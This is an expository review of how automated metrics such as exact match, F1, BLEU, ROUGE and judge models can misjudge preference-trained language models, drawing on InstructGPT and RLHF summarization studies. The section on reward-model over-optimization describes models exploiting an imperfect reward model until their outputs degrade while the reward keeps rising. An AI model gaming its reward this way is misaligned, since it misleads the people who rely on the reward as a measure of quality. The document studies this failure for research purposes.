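# The validity of automated metrics for language models trained on human preferences

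## What preference training changes and what automated metrics score

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and developers turn one into a chat assistant through several stages of training. One of the last is preference training, in which people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they choose. People usually like the resulting model better, but its scores often fall on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a mechanical scoring rule. The model may have become worse at the task, or it may only be writing its answers in a form that the benchmark's designers did not expect. Telling which has happened requires knowing roughly how the training works and what the scoring rules count.

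### From base model to preference-trained model

Training begins with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of text. It continues text in a likely way, which is not always what the user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's base model GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, produced three more writing assignments instead.

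Their remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned in stages. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is called an SFT model.

The later stages make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors, or labelers, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between six and 36 pairs. From such pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual loss for this step:

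$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r$ the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, it predicts the labeler's choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so the rewards increasingly match the labelers' choices.

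In the reinforcement-learning step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen. Without it, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the model could also collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

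The exact solution to this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Preference training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose the right answer to a question is "25 to 44", and the reward model scores a full sentence containing those figures one point higher than the figures alone. If $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the sentence against the bare figures by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Both answers are right, so this part of the training changes only the wording.

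Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the same solution so that the language model's own probabilities replace the reward. DPO then trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Neither method rewards matching a stored answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to look for responses that use clear language, answer the question the user meant to ask, and don't ramble. A model can do well by that standard and still score badly under a rule that checks only for three particular words.

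### Four ways to score an answer

The most common automated metrics compare the model's output with a reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 40.7% relied on it alone.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension benchmark, gave definitions of exact match and F1 that later question-answering tests widely adopted. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if what remains is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. It treats both texts as unordered collections of tokens and computes precision (the share of the model's tokens that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's tokens that are in the model's answer). The score is then

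$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on public datasets including DROP, whose questions require some counting or comparing within a passage. Their sample question gives the age distribution of a city and asks which age group had the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44". This answer has twelve tokens, or ten without the two articles, and three of the ten are in the reference. The table applies the SQuAD rules to this answer and three others.

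| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44 | 0 | 3/10 | 1 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 25 to 64 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | No |
| 18 to 24 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | No |

The full sentence is correct but loses more than half the credit, and it scores lower than an age group that does not appear in the passage. Human answers lose credit in the same way, though less of it. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, the humans reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough".

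For another dataset, which asks what a pronoun refers to, Ouyang and colleagues used a looser rule that checked only whether the output contained the target or the target contained the output. That rule would accept the full sentence about the age group, but it would also accept an answer that listed all five age groups in the passage.

Longer texts need other measures. BLEU, a machine translation metric designed by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002) explains that BLEU calculates the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a human reference translation, for each length from one to four words. It counts each n-gram no more often than a single reference contains it, so repeating a phrase beyond that doesn't raise the score. The score is the geometric mean of the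 four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 for a translation at least as long as the reference and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ for a shorter one, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ is the translation's length. Extra words need no separate penalty because they already lower the shares.

BLEU's designers had twenty judges rate translations of 50 Chinese sentences. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges. That is strong agreement, but the translations came from three machine translation systems from 2002 and two human translators, not from chat models, which might put a friendly sentence before the translation.

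*ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar measures for summaries. They count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Multiple-choice tests are often scored without the model writing an answer. The evaluator appends each option to the question, takes the probability that the model gives to the option's tokens, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the log-probability per token so that long options were not penalized for their length. (Their appendix says that the "lowest" average wins, presumably a mistake for the highest.) A chatty style cannot cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, because the model writes nothing. Preference training can still affect the result, because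 it shifts probability towards phrasings that people like, which may not include the test's options. The same probabilities also show a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its rate of correct answers. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4 before and after RLHF.

For some tasks, a program can check the result itself. A unit test runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the output with what correct code would return, so two very different programs can both pass. Mathematics benchmarks often check only the final number. Before either check, a script has to find the code or number inside a longer answer, and this step is the weak point. A model's score can rise or fall with how often the script succeeds. *MAPES* (2026), which presents a preference-training method, reports an unusually large gain on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K for one model, Qwen2.5-7B,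 and attributes part of the gain to better compliance with the answer format.

The remaining option is a judge model, a second language model that grades an answer to a question or picks the better of two answers. Bean and colleagues found judge models in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed and human ratings in 13.0%. A judge model can recognize a paraphrase that exact match would reject. But its verdict is also language model output, so it needs checking against human grades before anyone relies on it.

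### What the alignment tax assumes

Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its scores are evidence for claims about the ability it is meant to test. The term comes from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Researchers therefore check whether several tests of one ability agree, and whether they can be told apart from tests of other abilities.

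A metric is valid for comparing a model before and after preference training if a difference between the two scores is good evidence that one version does the task better. A metric that ranks base models correctly can still fail this requirement.

The usual measure of the harm from such training is the alignment tax, which Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT in the form of lower scores on several public datasets. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

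$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before alignment training, and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A positive result counts as a loss.

The subtraction makes sense only if the score means the same thing for both models. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance: two test-takers of equal ability must have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot take it for granted between language models with different fine-tuning. They use a simple equation in which a score equals $\alpha + \lambda\xi$ plus noise, with $\xi$ the ability, $\lambda$ the strength of its effect on the score, and $\alpha$ a constant that has nothing to do with ability.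 Put this into the tax formula, leave out the noise, and let $\lambda$ be the same for both models:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = (\alpha_{\text{pre}} - \alpha_{\text{safe}}) + \lambda(\xi_{\text{pre}} - \xi_{\text{safe}})$$

Only the second part is a loss of ability. If a new answer style lowers $\alpha$, the tax is positive even when ability is unchanged. In the DROP example, a model that used to write "25 to 44" and now writes the full sentence shows a tax of 0.54 on that question.

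This also affects how researchers explain the alignment tax. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) average the same subtraction over benchmarks and call the result forgetting. They sorted preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers and trained on each group separately. The group with the lowest length risk produced 0.38 points of forgetting, and a riskier group produced 1.77. They attribute this to pairs of unequal length pushing the model's parameters further from their starting values. But such pairs could also teach a model to write longer or shorter answers, which some metrics would also record as a loss, and the subtraction cannot separate the two effects. Sun and colleagues, who also study interference between parameters, accept that benchmark sensitivity may account for part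 of the tax.

### Four explanations of a fall, and how to check them

At least four things can produce a positive tax, and a single fall may have more than one of them behind it.

The easiest explanation to check is metric mismatch, where the answers are no worse but their new form scores badly. To test for it, researchers can rescore the same outputs with a rule that ignores form. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) did this for a model trained with a variant of DPO and tested on extracting items from company filings. Under strict string matching, its accuracy averaged 0.616 over eight training runs. Converting the answers to a standard form raised the score for the same outputs to 0.988. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors were differences in form, such as "Item 1" for "1". The result is clear evidence of a scoring problem but weaker evidence that the model would do as well on other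 data, since at least half of the 160 test items came from the same companies and filing sections as the preference data.

If rescoring does not close the gap, the cause may be an elicitation failure, in which the model can still do the task but the test prompt no longer brings the ability out. Evaluators can check for this by changing the prompt, for instance by spelling out the expected format or putting a few solved examples before the question. Prompts affect scores a good deal even without further training. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 F1 on DROP with an instruction alone and 35.3 with four extra passages and their questions as examples. If changing the prompt restores the score, the ability survived training, but this helps users less if they ask plain questions and never supply examples.

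A loss of quality is real if the answers are worse by a standard that does not depend on their form, and neither better scoring nor better prompting fixes them. The most direct evidence comes from people who judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They have to judge correctness rather than which answer they like, because the training optimized for what people like. Their instructions also need care. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Several judges per answer are better than one, since the labelers who produced that training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

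A loss can also be real but fall on tasks that users seldom bring. Comparing the test with actual use can show whether this is the case. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, about 57% were open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. Questions to be answered from a supplied text, like those in DROP and SQuAD, made up 2.6%. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) addresses the gap between benchmark scores and users' preferences by trying to build benchmarks that predict those preferences better. A comparison with use can show how many people a loss is likely to affect, but the loss is still real even if that number is small. OpenAI's figures also describe one company's early customers, most of whom it had admitted from a waitlist, and 2.6% of the prompts on a large service is still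 many questions.

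## Summaries that people preferred and ROUGE did not reward

A script can extract "25 to 44" from a full sentence and check it because the question has one right answer. A good summary can be worded in many ways, so a script cannot separate its content from its wording and check the content alone. When people prefer a model's summaries but its ROUGE scores do not improve, the only way to find out which measure is misleading is to examine how people judged the summaries.

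OpenAI researchers faced this problem two years before InstructGPT, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They used posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). To limit the effect of length, they kept 123,169 posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. More than half came from one forum about relationships. The researchers first trained SFT models to imitate the posters' summaries. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained reward models on them, and used RLHF to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

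In the main test, labelers compared each model's summary with the reference, which was the summary the poster had written. They preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summary 61% of the time and the larger preference-trained model's roughly 70% of the time. For an SFT model ten times the size of the smaller one, the figure was only 43%.

ROUGE did not show this improvement. With the sampling settings used in the human tests, the preference-trained models scored slightly lower than the SFT models. They scored higher at higher temperatures, where a model more often picks less probable tokens. Because the sign of the difference depends on the temperature, it is weak evidence of a decline and a poor measure of a change that labelers noticed easily.

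### How well the metrics predicted people's choices

The researchers also tested the metrics on individual choices. For pairs of summaries that the same model wrote of the same post, they checked how often each metric scored the labeler's choice higher. Random guessing would match the labeler half the time. The table gives the results for the 6.7B models.

| Predictor of a labeler's choice | Pairs from the SFT model | Pairs from the preference-trained model |
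|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Greater length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| More copying from the post | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Log-probability under the SFT model | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |

ROUGE was already a weak predictor of labelers' choices, no better than picking the longer summary, and on the preference-trained model's summaries it did no better than guessing. Labelers also agreed with each other less on these pairs, so the pairs were probably harder to judge, though the agreement figure has a standard error of six points. The reward model's accuracy fell about as much as ROUGE's, but from a higher level, and it still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did.

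Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so the table does not show whether ROUGE can rank two different models. Sometimes it could, as when the researchers applied their Reddit models to CNN and Daily Mail articles, and both ROUGE scores and labelers ranked the preference-trained models above the SFT models.

One reason for a metric to stop discriminating is that there is less left to detect. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a summary plus unrelated noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The correlation between score and quality is then

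$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the metric picks the better of two summaries with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. When quality varies as much as the noise, that is 75%. If training removes most of the bad summaries, so that quality varies only 0.3 times as much as the noise, the probability drops to 59%, even though the metric is unchanged. *References Matter* (2025) recounts that Maxime Peyrard found such a pattern in 2019, showing that metrics with a reasonable correlation on poorer summaries tend to diverge from each other on better ones.

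The other problem is that ROUGE measures similarity to a reference. A model that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score but could only tie with the references in a comparison. To win 61% of the comparisons, a model has to write something different. Good summaries of the same text also differ a great deal from each other. *References Matter* scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same texts, and the average ROUGE-L on three datasets was only 25 to 29 out of 100.

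Some reference summaries are bad, and a model can raise its ROUGE score by imitating their faults. On the news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 on a seven-point scale and the reference summary at 5.54. Part of the difference came from length, but after adjusting for it, the opening sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. The researchers then read 143 of the comparisons, including 20 in which the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

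### Whether the preferred summaries were better

All of this assumes that the labelers were choosing better summaries, and an earlier OpenAI experiment shows how that assumption can fail. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 60,000 labeler judgments of which of four summaries was best. Labelers then preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the references 96% of the time and to an SFT model's summaries 97% of the time. Its average score across three ROUGE variants was slightly lower than the SFT model's, at 11.2 against 11.9. On these numbers alone, this looks like a stronger version of the 2020 result.

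But the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news articles. Labelers liked copying enough to slightly prefer the first three sentences of a post to the model's summary. When the researchers made the four-way choices themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality they intended, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

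Copying did make the summaries more accurate. On a sample of 30 Reddit posts, the researchers found 26 of the model's summaries accurate, compared with eight of the SFT model's. Labelers who valued accuracy therefore had some reason to prefer the model's summaries, but its 96% win rate against human-written summaries greatly overstated its quality.

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected the data because of this. They trained the labelers, kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story might miss. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B SFT model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with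 each other (73%). These figures can't be compared directly with the 46% from 2019, because they measure agreement on choices between two summaries. Copying doesn't explain the new result either, since the larger preference-trained model copied slightly less than the SFT model of the same size.

Labelers also rated summaries from one to seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Summaries from the 6.7B preference-trained model received a seven for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the references.

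Coverage is easier in a longer summary, and the preference-trained models had learned to write close to the upper limit. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers fitted a logistic model to the comparisons, which can be written as

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the strength of the model that wrote each summary, $\ell$ for the summary's length and $\gamma$ for the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for model summaries over the references by about five points, to about 65% for the 6.7B model. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the SFT model of the same size. Some public rankings of chat models now make a similar adjustment.

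The adjustment for length may even be too strict, because a few extra words that cover an important point make a summary better. Metric mismatch best explains the Reddit result, given the advantage that remains after the adjustment, the ratings, and the labelers' agreement with researchers. But the result reflects OpenAI's criteria, since the researchers had selected labelers who shared their judgment, and it depends on references that Reddit users wrote hastily at the end of a post.

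### The reward model fails too

A reward model that predicts people's choices better than ROUGE does can still become unreliable as a metric when a model is optimized too strongly against it, a problem called over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, using different KL penalties to vary the amount of optimization, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, people's preference for them fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with people's actual preferences.

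The model that had moved furthest from its SFT model, with a KL divergence of 250, wrote summaries that were barely English. One, about a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The study's final models had KL divergences of only 14 and 18. The final reward models also had faults, though less severe ones. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher only about two thirds of the time, while people chose it about three quarters of the time.

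The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they scored the summaries with ROUGE than when they used the reward models.

Later work put the rise and fall into a formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained language models against an imperfect "proxy" reward model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

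$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things such as the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold reward is back at its starting value when $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times as far, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A stronger KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward available at a given distance.

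DPO can be overoptimized even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods well when GPT-4's judgments stand in for the gold reward. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a scaling law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. The law closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

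These three studies use models in place of human judges, which makes many measurements practical but does not prove that human preference follows the same curve. The Reddit experiment used human judges and found the same rise and fall. A high reward score is therefore poor evidence of quality in a model trained to maximize it, unless people have checked outputs from that stage of training.

### GPT-3's news summaries

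The gap between human preferences and ROUGE scores was larger for news. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems. BRIO's developers had fine-tuned it separately on two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including summarization on both datasets. The third system, text-davinci-002, was a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from OpenAI's Instruct series. It received only an instruction to summarize the article in a given number of sentences.

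OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained that version. It had fine-tuned the previous one, text-davinci-001, on prompts from customers and labelers. Those prompts included summarization but, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, not the standard news datasets. The comparison therefore shows how ROUGE scores change when a model stops imitating the references, but it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

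The researchers collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, so that none of the systems could have seen them paired with their summaries. For each article, three people from a pool of 60 per news source picked the best and worst summaries. They received no definition of quality and could pick more than one summary. The table shows the majority votes beside ROUGE-L scores on 500 older articles from each matching benchmark.

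| System | Voted best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Voted best, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

GPT-3 received the most votes on both the CNN and BBC benchmarks but had the lowest ROUGE-L on each. Earlier research had treated differences of five points or more as a reliable sign of what people prefer, yet GPT-3 scored 6.7 points below the runner-up in the CNN vote and 15.2 points below the runner-up in the BBC vote.

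The systems' training histories help explain this, because ROUGE was partly measuring whether a system had trained on a dataset's reference summaries. XSum's references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which the dataset's makers removed from the text. BRIO had learned to reconstruct those missing sentences, and on about 30% of the complete BBC articles its output was so poor that the researchers tried to repair it by hand before the test. T0 also outscored GPT-3 on every benchmark in the study except Newsroom, the only one of the four whose summaries T0 had not trained on.

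The three judges unanimously chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one judge put the runner-up first. GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries also averaged about 28 words, against 20 for the other two systems. The extra length may have won GPT-3 some votes, but neither that nor the judges' disagreement suggests that ROUGE ranked the systems correctly.

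Metrics that score summaries without references did not solve the problem. Several that check a summary's facts against the article gave GPT-3 low scores, although the researchers rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries. Some of these metrics had been trained to recognize factual summaries using the same reference summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) instead collected better references from paid freelance writers. Evaluators rated summaries by the best of ten language models, OpenAI's Instruct Davinci, as comparable to the freelancers'.

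### Overlap with better references

If weak references are much of the trouble, strong ones should help, and there is good evidence that they do. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write them. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the answer that the user had preferred 74.2% of the time. Choosing the longer answer worked 65.1% of the time, and two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the second.)

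Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement. One from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, worse than judging by length.

The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's answers had scored lowest. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. The average reached 45.9 when the model was trained with a reward model, and only 35.3 with random rewards. Because a judge model graded all four benchmarks, two people also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one. The first person rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as its counterpart in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%.

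That test is small, and both judges were co-authors, although they had not seen any outputs beforehand. The percentages also count ties in BLEU's favor. On the pairs where both judges had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result makes a large loss of quality unlikely, but it would take an equivalence test to show that the two methods do not differ meaningfully.

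BLEU's success here is compatible with ROUGE's failure on Reddit. Chang and colleagues used references from models that were often stronger than the ones they were judging or training, so responses closer to the reference were usually better. The Reddit models were already better than their references. Arena pairs also come from two different models, which tends to make the difference in quality larger and easier to detect. BLEU still performed poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different. A developer training the strongest model available also has no better model to supply the references.

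Good references are not always enough either. For *References Matter*, three graduate students rated how four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, summarized 48 documents in 12 genres. Each document had five reference summaries written to careful guidelines. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings, less than they did for summaries by systems from 2017 to 2019, and adding references did not help. The four models received similar average ratings, so a metric had little difference to detect. ROUGE still appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers the researchers surveyed.

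Other recent results mostly agree. *BALSAM* (2025) collected 16,764 human judgments of 22 models' answers in Arabic and found that they correlated very poorly with ROUGE and BLEU. Using a language model to extract the answer from the surrounding text generally improved the correlations, which suggests that the form of the output caused some of the problem. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, a 2026 review, lists correlations of about 0.25 to 0.45 for the two metrics, but also a study in which higher BLEU scores went with higher human ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2008 study that had already found a low correlation between ROUGE and human ratings of meeting summaries.

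In *BALSAM*, judge models agreed with people much better than the overlap metrics did, but they have a bias of their own. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analyzed more than 94,000 verdicts on pairs of human and machine summaries and found that judge models favored the machine's summary more often as its overlap with the human one decreased. Some of that preference may be justified, since the students in *References Matter* also tended to rate machine summaries above human ones. Separating bias from a real difference in quality would require human verdicts on the same pairs.

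## InstructGPT's lower scores on public datasets

OpenAI compared ROUGE with human judgments of the same summaries, but for InstructGPT it collected human judgments on one set of prompts and ran automated metrics on another. Labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on customers' requests, while InstructGPT's scores fell on several public datasets. Both results can be correct, so the labelers' preference does not show whether the lower scores came from a problem with the scoring or a real decline in performance.

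### What people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their main test prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. They split the data by customer, so no customer's prompts were in both the training and test sets. The test set had about 3,200 prompts, on average fewer than two per customer.

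Labelers compared every model's answers with those of the 175B SFT model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Against a much weaker baseline, all the better models would have won almost every time, and the test could not have ranked them.

Labelers rated GPT-3's answers lowest, followed by those of GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, the SFT models and, at the top, the preference-trained models. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to the 175B GPT-3's.

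Some of that advantage came from the prompts, because base models respond poorly to bare instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a prefix that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used whichever of their four candidates the reward model scored highest. With this few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request, GPT-3 lost 71% of the time, down from 85%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that change reduces the reward difference by nearly half, from 1.73 to 0.90. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), similarly describes the training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into pretraining.

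The customers had also written these prompts for an instruction-following model, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Those prompts tend to be texts for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after the second name. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

Another worry was that the models had learned the tastes of the 40 or so labelers who trained them. To check, the researchers hired other labelers who had produced none of the training data. These held-out labelers came through the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI, but took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did, and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers.

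The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labelers in the fifth group 69.6%. Most of what the models had learned was therefore shared across labelers.

Using held-out labelers protects against overfitting to particular individuals, but the evaluators were still not a sample of users, and nobody in the study judged answers to their own requests. Labelers had to guess from the prompt what the customer wanted, and to save money, only one person judged most of the comparisons. Still, the 85% preference for InstructGPT held up with new customers, new labelers and a different style of prompt, which is strong evidence that it was better at what these customers asked for.

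### Scores on the public datasets

The researchers then ran the models on standard tests. SQuADv2 extends the SQuAD reading test with questions that cannot be answered from the passage, and the researchers prompted the model to reply "Not in background" to these. In QuAC, the model answers a series of questions about one passage, as in a conversation. Both tests are scored with F1, as DROP is. A translation test on 1,500 French sentences is scored with BLEU. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and in RTE, it judges whether a passage supports a conclusion.

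The table gives the scores of the 175B models. PPO is the preference-trained model, named after its reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization. PPO-ptx, the version Ouyang and colleagues usually mean by InstructGPT, was also trained on some of GPT-3's original training text. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained an instruction but no worked examples from other passages or items.

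| Dataset and metric | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, F1 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, F1 | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, F1 | Zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| | Few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English, BLEU | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
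| | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | Zero-shot | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| | Few-shot | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| RTE, accuracy | Zero-shot | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.704 | 0.668 |
| | Few-shot | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.765 |

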